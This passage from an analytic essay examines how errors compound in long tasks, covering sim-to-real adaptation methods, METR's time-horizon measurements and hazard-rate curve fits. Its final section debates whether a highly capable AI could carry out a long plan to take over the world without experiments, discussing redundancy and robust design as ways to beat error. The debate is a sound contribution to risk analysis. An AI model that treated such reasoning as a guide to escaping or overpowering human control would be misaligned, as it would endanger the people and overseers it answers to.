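Updating beliefs during a run works only if the errors have a common cause. One friction value affects every push on the table, so the agent can learn from the first few pushes how to make the rest. On a combination lock with errors at independent states, the agent can't use the outcome at one state to predict the next, so its success rate is still (1 − ε)^H. Many tasks fall between these cases. If the arm has to work on ten tables with unrelated friction values and needs seven risky steps to learn each, it survives all 70 steps with probability 0.95^70, or about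 3%. With belief updating, the exponent is therefore the number of steps the agent needs for learning, which stops growing only if the agent stops encountering new unknowns.

### Domain randomisation with memory

Engineers can train a policy to do this updating instead of calculating beliefs at every step. In *domain randomisation*, the simulator draws new values for friction, mass or other unknowns at the start of each attempt. A policy without memory has to choose actions that work tolerably for all these values, but one with memory, usually a recurrent neural network, can infer the current values from the results of its early actions and adapt. If training succeeds completely, the policy is optimal for a Bayes-adaptive process whose prior is the distribution of the randomised values.

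*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) bounds how much such a policy loses compared with the best policy for the real environment. Rewards arrive at every step, so the loss can be as large as H. The main results assume that one of M candidate models is exactly the real environment. Two candidates are *separated* by δ if, for some state and action, the absolute differences between their next-state probabilities add up to at least δ.

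| Candidates | Memory | How the loss can grow with H |
|---|---|---|
| Separated | Yes | Powers of log H |
| Possibly almost identical | Yes | About √H |
| Possibly almost identical | No | In proportion to H in the worst case |
| Some states can't be left | Yes | In proportion to H in the worst case |

In the separated case, the bound is

D × M³ × log(MH) × log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴,

up to a constant, where S is the number of states. D, the *diameter*, limits how many steps on average it takes to get from any state to any other by the quickest policy. Without separation, the bound is D × √(M³H log(MH)). No policy can avoid a loss of order √H in the worst case, because near-identical candidates take a long time to tell apart. A task 100 times as long then loses about ten times as much in total, ignoring the logarithm, so the average loss per step falls by a factor of ten.

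The proof for separated candidates uses a simple policy that goes to the states where the candidates disagree, tries the informative actions until only one candidate remains, and then follows the best policy for that candidate. If this simple policy loses at most C in every candidate, the randomised policy loses at most C on average across the M candidates, because it maximises the average reward. Its loss in any one candidate can't be negative, so its loss in the real environment is at most the total across all M candidates, which is at most MC.

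For long tasks with fatal errors, the most important assumption is finite diameter, which requires that the agent can always get back to any state. This rules out tasks where the puck can fall off the table or the robot can break. Chen and colleagues prove that without this assumption the loss can be of order H. Suppose the arm must choose one of two boxes for the puck at the first step, the chosen box then locks, and the candidates differ only in which box holds the reward. Memory doesn't help in this case because the evidence arrives after the decision.

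Continuous unknowns such as friction allow infinitely many candidates, so the bound includes a factor of 1/ν, where ν is the probability that a random draw lands close enough to the real environment. A wider range is more likely to contain the true values, but tripling the ranges of five parameters makes a nearby draw 243 times less likely and weakens the bound by the same factor. Randomising the wrong parameters also excludes the real environment. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which varying the dynamics was not enough to get a four-legged robot to work. The engineers first had to improve the simulation of its motors, and then randomised only what remained uncertain.

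### SCOUT and the ambiguous doors

A recurrent policy has no explicit check on what it has inferred. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) adds one in a system called SCOUT, which keeps a *belief vector*, a list of numbers that describes an object's hidden properties. One network uses this vector to choose actions, and another uses it to predict what each action will do. After each action, SCOUT compares the prediction with the real outcome and adjusts the vector by gradient descent to reduce the error over all the actions tried so far. The networks' weights stay fixed. Updating the vector to better explain past outcomes therefore also changes the next action.

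The training data come from a simulator and deliberately include wrong actions and their results. For each example, the system adjusts the vector to fit a history of attempts, then chooses the next action. Training changes the networks and the starting vector so that a few adjustments to the vector lead to the correct action.

The ambiguous-door test uses simulated doors that look alike when closed but open in one of four ways (push or pull, on the left or right). The robot has to find the correct way and open the door fully within 20 physical steps.

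| Method | Success | Computing time, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Same type of policy, no adaptation | 61% | 0.002 |
| Same type of policy, network encodes the history | 68% | 0.004 |
| HAVE, a verifier picks from 5 proposals | 82% | 0.757 |
| HAVE, a verifier picks from 20 proposals | 84% | 1.876 |
| SCOUT, 1 adaptation step | 83% | 0.012 |
| SCOUT, 5 adaptation steps | 97% | 0.052 |

Each adaptation step adjusts the belief vector without another pull on the door, so the gain from 83% to 97% came from getting more out of the same kind of evidence. The network that encodes the history is the closest to domain randomisation with memory, and the 29-point gap suggests that a learned summary can waste much of what the robot has observed. The gap was much smaller on tasks with shorter histories. Sliding a brick with unknown friction took SCOUT 3.4 attempts on average and the history network 3.9.

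Li and colleagues also tested what the vector represents. They used SCOUT to fit it to three failures on one door, then reused it unchanged on a door that looked different but opened the same way. Of the 100 actions the policy then rated highest, 91% were of the right type, compared with 26% without adaptation. On a real robot, SCOUT needed an average of 2.2 attempts to pick up an unevenly weighted bar, compared with 3.3 for the policy without adaptation, and 2.9 attempts to push it, compared with 5.6.

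Unlike a Bayes-adaptive agent, SCOUT keeps one best guess instead of a probability for each possibility. It also learns to imitate correct actions, so its training doesn't reward actions that only gather information. This doesn't hurt SCOUT's performance on the doors, because if the robot pulls in the wrong direction, the door stays closed and the robot can try again.

### Correcting a world model as it runs

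Other systems revise the world model itself. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) executes the first few actions of a plan, adjusts part of the model to reduce its prediction error on recent observations, and then replans. One small adjustment per plan is often enough. The paper compares this method with a fixed model that replans just as often, which isolates the benefit of revising the model. In a version of Push-T with little training data, revision raised success from 28% to 61%, while a fixed model trained on 16 times as many recordings reached only 44%. Success often stopped rising after the first few plans with the fixed model but kept rising with the revised one.

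Niu and colleagues studied which errors these adjustments correct. At many points in a simulated run, they tried nine actions from the same state and split the model's error into a part common to all nine and a part that depended on the action. On an object shape the model had never seen, AdaJEPA cut the common part, measured as squared error, by 54% but the action-dependent part by only 7%. Success rose from 25% to 52%. In a related version that adapts only the predictor, adding just the common correction to the original model recovered 91% of the gain.

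The common correction, which is the same for every action, helps because it moves the planner's goal back to the right place. The action-dependent part barely improves because the agent sees the result of only one action in each state it visits. Many of the corrections apply only to the current run. When Niu and colleagues carried a common correction over to the next run, the agent succeeded less often than it did with the unrevised model.

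Like the operator who adapts passively, an agent that revises its model this way can stay wrong about actions it never tries. *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (Mete, Kalathil and Kumar, 2026) counters this by favouring revisions that make the goal look easier to reach, as long as they fit the observations. This optimism replaces calculating the value of information and takes less computation. As with the always-optimistic simulators described earlier, the agent discovers misplaced optimism by acting on it, which helps only if it survives the failure.

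In tests that adapted only the predictor, ordinary revision raised success by 6.9 percentage points on average over the fixed model, and optimistic revision by 13.5. When the colours in Push-T changed, ordinary revision raised success from 38% to 41% and optimistic revision to 55%. In a navigation task with corrupted images, both kinds of revision lowered success from 61% to between 57% and 58%.

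### When no candidate is true

Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with one another. Their probabilities always add up to 1, even if all of them are wrong, and a candidate that starts with probability zero stays there. As evidence accumulates, the belief settles on the candidate whose predictions fit the observations best, even if that fit is poor.

Suppose a push actually works 50% of the time. Its chance of success is 70% in one candidate model and 90% in the other, and the agent initially considers the two models equally likely. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the first model by 0.7/0.9, and each failure multiplies them by 0.3/0.1. After ten successes and ten failures, the odds are about 4,800 to 1, so the agent is 99.98% sure of a model that overestimates the push's chance of success by 20 percentage points. If another method works 60% of the time, the agent will keep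 choosing the push, and each further result will on average make it more certain of the wrong model.

The agent can also become sure of one model by chance. If pushes succeed 50% of the time and two candidate models predict 40% and 60%, the models are equally wrong, and each result multiplies the odds between them by 1.5 in favour of one or the other. After 400 pushes, a typical imbalance of 20 between successes and failures gives odds of about 3,300 to 1 for one model, though later results can reverse them.

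The candidate that predicts best may also lead the agent to choose bad actions. Its predictions have been tested only on actions the agent has taken, mostly in the middle of the table, so it may be the candidate that leaves out a hole near the edge. Confidence makes this worse, because a Bayes-adaptive agent that is almost certain assigns no value to further tests.

Learned systems have the same limit, though it is less obvious. SCOUT can express only the beliefs that its vector learned to represent during training. When Li and colleagues left some ranges of a bar's centre of mass out of training, SCOUT needed an average of 4.6 attempts to pick up bars in those ranges, compared with 2.3 in the ranges it had trained on. This was a mild test, because the missing values lay between familiar ones. Wang and colleagues found that revision helped only modestly when either the moving block or the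 fixed reference block turned red, probably because their model used colour to tell the two apart. In *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (2026), a robot plans with a list of learned action types. Replanning raised its success rate by 9 percentage points for two-action plans and by 12 for five-action plans, but replanning was unlikely to help when the list lacked the action type the task required.

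An agent can detect the problem by comparing the model it favours directly with the observations, rather than with other candidates. If a push worked 70% of the time, 10 or fewer successes in 20 tries would occur only about 5% of the time, and 50 or fewer in 100 less than once in 10,000. Such a mismatch shows that the true model is missing from the list, but doesn't identify it. Adding more candidates can help, but it slows learning. The agent can also act more cautiously until its predictions improve. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a robot with a safety filter that takes over when the planned action looks dangerous, and that intervenes earlier when the world model's recent predictions have been poor. With the model's ordinary errors, the robot succeeded about as often with this filter as with others and had the fewest failures. When the researchers added further mismatches between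 the model and its observations, the robot had the highest success rate with this filter.

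## What measured success rates show

Testing the exponential formula requires results from the same agent on tasks of many lengths. The best-known collection comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. In 2025, METR's results seemed to fit a constant error rate, which would make success fall exponentially with task length. By February 2026, the main advocate of the constant rate no longer supported it. Agents' success on long tasks falls more slowly than the formula predicts, and nobody yet knows why, or how reliable agents are on short tasks.

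### Measuring length in human time

The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Their lengths range from a second to more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically gets about four human attempts, and that METR relies on an expert's estimate instead for 29% of the tasks.

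Each agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks every run as a pass or a failure. METR then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task of length t:

p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β].

Here h is the *50% time horizon*, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls around that point. With β = 1, the success rate is 50% at h, 33% at 2h and 20% at 4h. Statisticians call this curve *log-logistic*. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

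A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent can work on its own. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The human times are those of a newcomer to the project, such as a freelancer, and an employee who knows the code would often need less time.

### A half-life for AI agents

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time, whatever has happened before. Its chance of success is then

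S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀),

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks succeeds 25% of the time on two-hour tasks and about 6% on four-hour tasks. This is (1 − ε)^H again, with H counted in human minutes and ε equal to about 1.15% per minute. The horizon behaves like the half-life of a radioactive atom, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

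This model explains why an agent that can do a day's work may fail at two days' work. If the agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's part and a 50% chance of then getting through Tuesday's, it has a 25% chance of completing both. In this model, dividing the task differently doesn't change the total risk, so sixty one-minute pieces carry the same risk as six ten-minute ones.

If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in METR's original suite of 170 tasks, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise. An exponential curve, which has one free parameter where METR's curve has two, fitted the success rates of some agents better than METR's curve and others worse.

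If the failure rate were constant, the 99% horizon would be about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, and each further nine (99.9%, 99.99%) would divide it by ten. The 50% horizon was doubling about every seven months, so agents would need roughly four more years to succeed 99% of the time on tasks they could do 50% of the time. Ord also took the constant rate's good fit as a sign that tasks consist of many parts that all have to go right, and that agents rarely recover from earlier mistakes.

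People seemed to follow a different curve. In METR's data, they succeeded on about 50% of tasks that take an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would then imply 6% at 12 hours, but the measured figure was above 20%. This might mean that people repair their mistakes. However, Ord pointed out that the human curve also pools people of different ability, and the weaker ones account for more of the failures on short tasks.

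### The constant rate withdrawn

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a *Weibull curve*, the usual next step in survival analysis when a constant hazard rate looks too simple:

S(t) = exp[−(t/λ)^k].

The scale λ stretches or shrinks the whole curve. The shape parameter k determines how the hazard rate changes over time, since the rate is proportional to t^(k − 1). When k = 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is exponential. The rate rises with time when k is above 1, as with worn machine parts, and falls when k is below 1. With k = 0.6, the rate ten hours into a task is 40% of the rate after one hour.

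Every AI agent had a k below 1. It was typically about 0.6, ranging from 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models, and was about 0.37 for people. Newer models had longer horizons because their λ was larger, while k changed little between generations.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published on 4 February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis that the hazard rate is constant. The persuasive evidence was that k was below 1 for every model, by a statistically significant margin. The better fit alone would not have settled the matter, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

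The table compares four curves that all give a 50% success rate at one hour. The log-logistic curve has β = 0.83, which makes it as steep at one hour as the Weibull curve with k = 0.6.

| Curve | 1 minute | 6 minutes | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, k = 1 | 99% | 93% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% | 52 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 94% | 84% | 35% | 20% | 9% | 3 seconds |
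| Log-logistic, β = 0.83 | 97% | 87% | 36% | 24% | 15% | 14 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 | 86% | 74% | 41% | 31% | 22% | 0.04 seconds |

A lower k raises the success rate on long tasks and lowers it on short ones. At eight times the 50% horizon, an agent with k = 0.6 succeeds more than twenty times as often as one with a constant failure rate, but it fails about five times as often on one-minute tasks. The last row uses the human value of k, and its 22% success rate at eight times the horizon agrees with the human success rate at 12 hours. The same row gives a 99% horizon of a twenty-fifth of a second, which is absurd for people and suggests that these curves are unreliable far from the data.

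Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, which is what a low, human-like k would produce. Contrary to Ord's expectation, the fit gave it a λ close to the human value and a k like that of other agents. Ord suspected noise, since there is little data on any single model.

### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

The log-logistic curve fitted Hamilton's data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but the difference was too small to choose between them. The curves nearly coincide in the middle, but Ord reports that the Weibull 99% horizon is only a twentieth of the log-logistic one. For a job that needs 99% reliability, an agent that could be trusted with twenty minutes of work according to the log-logistic curve could be trusted with only one minute according to the Weibull. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seems more plausible before considering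 the data.

More runs on the existing tasks would not settle this. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because an accurate estimate would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort it. For example, if one task in a hundred has a faulty scoring program that rejects correct answers, even a perfect agent scores only 99%.

Failures on easy tasks also affect the estimates for hard ones. METR (2026) reported that when an analyst changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changes only improved its record. The log-logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so it can fit a few failures there only by becoming shallower everywhere, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the failures made the curve steeper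 and almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

Much of the apparent fall in Opus 4.6's hazard rate also depends on a few failures at tasks that should have been easy. The model's original 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, whereas a constant hazard rate would make it a third. A Weibull curve through the two original points has k = 0.49. With the altered results, the same calculation gives k of at least 0.75.

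Such failures may never disappear. One of the alternatives METR tried multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, on the grounds that people fail at trivial tasks perhaps once in 100 or 200 tries. This caps predicted success at 99.5%, so no task is short enough to give a 99.9% horizon.

METR tested this curve and ten others by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A log-logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted best, though the Weibull curve and several others did about equally well. Under reasonable alternatives, the 50% horizon of recent models fell by up to 35% and the 80% horizon rose by up to 100%.

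### Horizons in late 2026

The horizons have grown quickly. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. In January, Cotra had expected the best model to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this was much too low. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model succeeded at so many of the longest tasks that those tasks did little to limit the upper end of the estimate.

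METR marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable in May, when it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

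METR released a new version of its chart in November, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The accompanying post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress on some capabilities remained exponential but that models were weaker on tasks requiring judgement. METR staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

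Exact horizons depend on human completion times, which METR often had to guess. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the suite it introduced in January, METR (2026) had measured times for only five. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in these analyses, so the horizons' growth rate is better established than their current length.

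Horizons for ordinary work may be much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures for how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison mixes different kinds of tasks, and part of the difference probably comes from the extrapolation. Still, METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it.

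The effect of such a gap depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If the benchmark predicts 80% success on a task and real work shrinks the horizon by a factor of 33, an agent with a constant rate would succeed at 0.8^33, or 0.06%, of real tasks of that length. With k = 0.6, it would succeed at about 16%.

### What a falling rate could mean

A k below 1 in METR's data can't establish that an agent becomes more reliable the longer it works. The data record only whether a run passed, not when it went wrong, so the hazard rate comes from comparing success on short tasks with success on different, longer tasks.

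As an earlier section showed, a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a falling rate even if the rate is constant within each task. METR's tasks are such a mixture. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been an independent coin toss, six runs on the same task would have had the same result only 3% of the time. Across 26 AI systems, Nguyen and Fithian found that the runs in 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed. If runs were independent and followed METR's curve, that figure would be about 60%.

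When an agent repeatedly fails the same task, it may lack a skill it needs or misread the instructions the same way each time, and agreement between runs doesn't show which. In either case, the failure is more like the fixed errors of a policy computed with an inaccurate simulator than like random slips, and another attempt by the same agent seldom helps.

A long task may also contain fewer decisive actions per hour than a short one. Suppose each decisive action has a constant, independent chance of ruining the task, but the number of such actions grows only as t^0.6, where t is the time a person would take. A task ten times as long then has about four times as many decisive actions, and the chance of success follows exactly a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. The formula (1 − ε)^H would still hold, provided H counted decisive actions instead of human time. This is plausible, since METR notes that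 agents often write all at once what a person would build up step by step.

Inaccurate human times flatten the curve further, because some tasks listed as long are really short, and some listed as short are really long. METR estimates that 80% of the expert guesses are within a factor of four of the true length. If every length were a guess that inaccurate, a truly constant rate would look like a Weibull curve with k of about 0.8. Most lengths come from timed attempts and are more accurate, so this error alone is unlikely to bring k down to 0.6. Its effect is probably largest among the longest tasks, where most lengths are guesses.

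Even when human time is measured accurately, it tracks difficulty unevenly. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a model that estimates how hard each task is for AI systems and relates this difficulty to human time through a flexible curve shared by all the systems. Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Under a constant failure rate, an agent with a 15-minute horizon should succeed at 91% of two-minute tasks and 25% of half-hour ones. The measured success rates of agents of about that ability change far less over this range.

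The flat stretch also affects comparisons between agents. An agent needs to improve much less to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's two models predicted held-out results better than the baseline on all twelve of their measures, mostly because they gave better estimates for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the curves nearly coincide. None of the 228 tasks takes people longer than 30 hours, so we can't tell from these data whether difficulty flattens again or rises more steeply beyond that.

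METR's tasks also differ from the formula's in a more basic way. The agents work in real computing environments, where they can run a program, read the error message and change the code. Their success rates therefore include recovery through feedback, which the simplest formula leaves out. METR also excludes long tasks made of separable parts. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task might instead be the repair of a complex system in which each fix reveals another fault. Such a task is usually harder as well as longer, so its lower success rate doesn't isolate the effect of length.

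### Errors within one long run

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a task whose steps are all equally simple, to isolate the effect of task length. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. Each turn, it gets some of those words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure must come from carrying out the steps.

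Small differences in accuracy per step had large effects on how far models got. Among models that were nearly perfect on the first turn, larger ones kept the total right for many more turns. This is consistent with (1 − ε)^H. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks minor in a short test, but it multiplies the number of steps a model can take before its chance of success falls to 50% by about ten. Progress can therefore appear to be slowing on a benchmark of short tasks while the length of task a model can complete is still growing fast.

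However, accuracy per step fell as the run went on, even though the later steps were no harder than the first. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as right if the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier mistakes did not automatically count against later turns.

Part of the decline came from the growing length of the text the model had to read. To look for a further cause, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on a later turn. The more errors the history contained, the more likely the model was to make another, an effect they called *self-conditioning*. Language models learn to continue text in keeping with what came before, which is apparently why a history full of wrong sums leads to more of them.

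Here the hazard rate rises during a run, whereas a Weibull k below 1 seems to suggest that it falls. The results are compatible because METR compares different tasks, while Sinha and colleagues followed the same task from step to step. But together they make it hard to read METR's falling rate as evidence that agents become less likely to fail at each step as they work.

Self-conditioning increases the expected number of mistakes in a run without changing the chance of a perfect run, (1 − ε)^H. Suppose the error rate is 0.1% until the first mistake and 1% afterwards. The chance of a perfect run of 1,000 steps is still 37%, because the higher rate applies only after a mistake. But the run contains about 4.3 mistakes on average, compared with one at a constant rate of 0.1%. Self-conditioning can therefore make a task fail if the task tolerates two or three mistakes but not ten. Ross and Bagnell's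 imitator has a similar problem after it first departs from the expert.

Larger models still showed self-conditioning, but letting models reason at length before answering largely removed it. Reasoning also let them carry out many more steps in a single turn. GPT-5, the best model in the comparison, completed more than 1,000. So a rising error rate is not inevitable in models that produce text one token at a time, contrary to what LeCun's argument would suggest.

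The running-total task leaves out most of what makes real work hard, including deciding what to do next. It also gives no feedback, so a model that adds two numbers wrongly receives only the next pair of words. In METR's tasks, an agent can notice an error, as a programmer does when a test fails, and may be able to repair it.

### Policies trained in learned simulators

None of these agents worked out its policy in a simulator of the task. The nearest such test over a very long horizon is in the video game Minecraft. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, an agent that learns a world model from recordings of people playing and then practises inside the model by reinforcement learning, without ever playing the real game during training. It then has to find a diamond in the real game, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard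 actions chosen from the screen image.

Finding a diamond in Minecraft requires a series of tools, each needed for the next stage. Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of its games and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%. It was the first agent to find diamonds without practicing in the real game. Practice in the world model made it more successful than imitation alone.

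If every failure came from an independent fatal error, a success rate of 0.7% over 20,000 actions would imply an ε of about 0.00025, or one fatal error in 4,000 actions. But the failures were concentrated later in the game, so a constant error rate fitted to the final result would predict far too many at the start. Roughly a third of the games that reached a stone pickaxe went on to an iron one, and only about one in 40 of those ended with a diamond. Diamonds are rare and lie deep underground, so many of the games that failed at this last stage may have run out of time searching, without any single fatal action.

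The final success rate also doesn't measure how much of the loss came from the world model. An agent may fail in the real game because the model was inaccurate, or because the agent had not learned to find diamonds even in the model. Separating these causes requires success rates from both the model and the real game. In the puck-pushing experiment, the policy had already learned the task in simulation, so its failure on the real arm suggested that the simulator was inaccurate.

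Physical robots have so far been tested on shorter tasks. *WorldArena 2.0* measured gains in bottle-lifting at only one task length, so its results can't show whether success would fall exponentially if the robot had to lift ten bottles in a row.

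## Can a highly capable AI carry out a long plan it has never practised?

The agents in these tests attempted tasks that people already know how to do, and many could check their work along the way. An AI planning something nobody has done before has less information to guide it. Several writers argue that such a plan will contain too many mistakes to work without practice, however intelligent the planner. They rarely write down (1 − ε)^H, but their argument similarly assumes that errors keep occurring, that they are fatal, and that the planner can't catch them in time.

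### The case for trial and error

*Contra EY* (Sokolsky, 2022) responds to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose warnings, as Sokolsky reads them, assume that an AI could develop new technologies with little trial and error. Sokolsky accepts that an AI could out-think all of humanity, but not that it could skip the experiments. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days because its engineers could draw on decades of aviation. The Wright brothers, who had much less to draw on, took four years to build a working aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. Sokolsky expects an AI to need at least 30 years before robots could replace the human labour its plans depend on.

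The history is weak evidence for that figure. A commenter on the post points out that some technologies, such as submarines, advanced slowly because few people were working on them. Better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments, even if it can't speed up each one. Sokolsky quotes another commenter's estimate that a computer chip takes 14 to 24 weeks to go through an existing production line. At that speed, 20 rounds of building and testing take five to nine years, but a planner that gets the design right in five rounds needs 16 to 28 months.

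In a related argument, the journalist Timothy B. Lee writes in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023) that a chess program can look dozens of moves ahead because it has the complete rules, while most real problems depend on facts that someone has to discover, as Thomas Edison did by trying 1,600 materials for a light bulb filament. Lee compares an AI that has read everything to a physics student who reaches the frontier of the subject after 20 textbooks and would learn little from another 180. Much of the remaining knowledge is in private databases and people's heads. Simulation doesn't remove the need for this knowledge, because an accurate simulator itself requires a lot of real-world data, as Lee argues in a later Understanding AI essay, *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*.

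The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Lee interviewed, replied that a more intelligent designer can choose designs that work despite the uncertainty. Lego bricks, for example, click into place without anyone measuring them. Such designs can be far more reliable. Suppose a machine needs all of its 100 parts to work, and the planner's estimate of each part's strength has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 5%. If each part tolerates an error of 5%, each part works 68% of the time and the whole machine almost never works. Raising the tolerance to 15% makes the whole machine work 76% of the time.

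However, the planner has to know how uncertain it is. If the standard deviation is really 10%, the machine with the 15% tolerance would work less than once in a million attempts. Without experiments, the planner may find it as hard to estimate its own error as to estimate the strength of the parts.

### Simulation in place of experiments

A planner could try to run its experiments in a simulator. A comment on Sokolsky's post explains why this is difficult even when the laws of physics are known. Simulators usually approximate continuous processes in small time steps, and shorter steps give more accurate results but take longer to compute. Electronic engineers therefore use quick simulations for everyday design and may save the detailed ones, which can take days, for the most critical part of a board. The comment mentions an Nvidia AI system that cut one calculation from three hours to three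 seconds with 94% accuracy, but an engineer would still want the slow version before paying for manufacture.

Another commenter replied that a planner can avoid the hard problems and prepare backups for the rest. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and each method the planner might use for a step works 94% of the time. With one method per step, the plan succeeds 0.2% of the time. With three independent methods per step, it succeeds 98% of the time, provided the planner notices each failure and can still try the next method. If the same fault in the simulator spoils all three methods at 1% of steps, success falls to about 36%, and adding more methods from that simulator can't raise it above 37%.

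Some people who expect more from simulation point out that the world consists of many identical parts. A simulation of a million identical atoms needs the properties of only one, so it has far fewer unknowns than a general-purpose model of the same size and needs much less data. The planner could then fit a less compute-intensive model to the simulation and use it to simulate something larger, working up from atoms to molecules, cells and eventually people.

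Sharing parameters reduces the data a simulator needs, but an error in a shared parameter affects every part. If a simulated puck travels 0.1% too far with each push, it is a whole push ahead after 1,000 pushes, whereas independent errors of that size would typically add up to about 3% of a push. Each simpler model also leaves something out, and the planner may need an experiment to learn what matters. Besides the laws, the planner has to know how the parts are arranged at the start, which in some systems it can never measure precisely enough.

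### What chaos rules out

Pinball is a common example. Heninger (2023) works out what happens when a ball hits a round disk of radius R. If the ball arrives a small distance db to one side of its expected path, it touches the disk at an angle that differs by

dθ = db / (R cos θ),

where θ is the expected angle, and it leaves in a direction that differs by 2dθ. The gap between the expected and real paths then widens until the next collision. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the growth as a factor of about five per bounce. An error of a thousandth of a millimetre therefore becomes about 8 cm after seven bounces. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely buys only four more. Ganguly (2025) states the general principle that a deterministic system with this kind of growth has a finite prediction horizon if observers can measure it only with finite precision.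 No amount of intelligence removes that limit.

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, apply this idea to strategy. They argue that sophisticated forecasting methods lose their advantage over simple rules of thumb at longer horizons, as happens with the weather. Companies and countries involve many people who react to one another, so an AI might make a far better engineer than a person but not a much better chief executive. Barak and Edelman compare long-term planning by AI with planning by people who have AI tools for short-term work. They doubt that the AI would have a decisive advantage, though they don't claim that it couldn't plan for the long term.

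Barak and Edelman's evidence includes cognitive test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average for Swedish men, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, and mayors 0.6. They argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, at around three standard deviations above the average.

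But we would also expect these scores if intelligence is one of many useful traits. Suppose leadership depends equally on ten independent traits, and companies pick the best person in a thousand on the total. The average leader is then only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in each trait. An AI that was average in nine of them but ten standard deviations above the mean in the tenth would nearly match these leaders' average total. This assumes that extra intelligence keeps adding to the total at the same rate, which Barak and Edelman dispute. The Swedish data can't settle that dispute because they don't include anyone so far above the human range.

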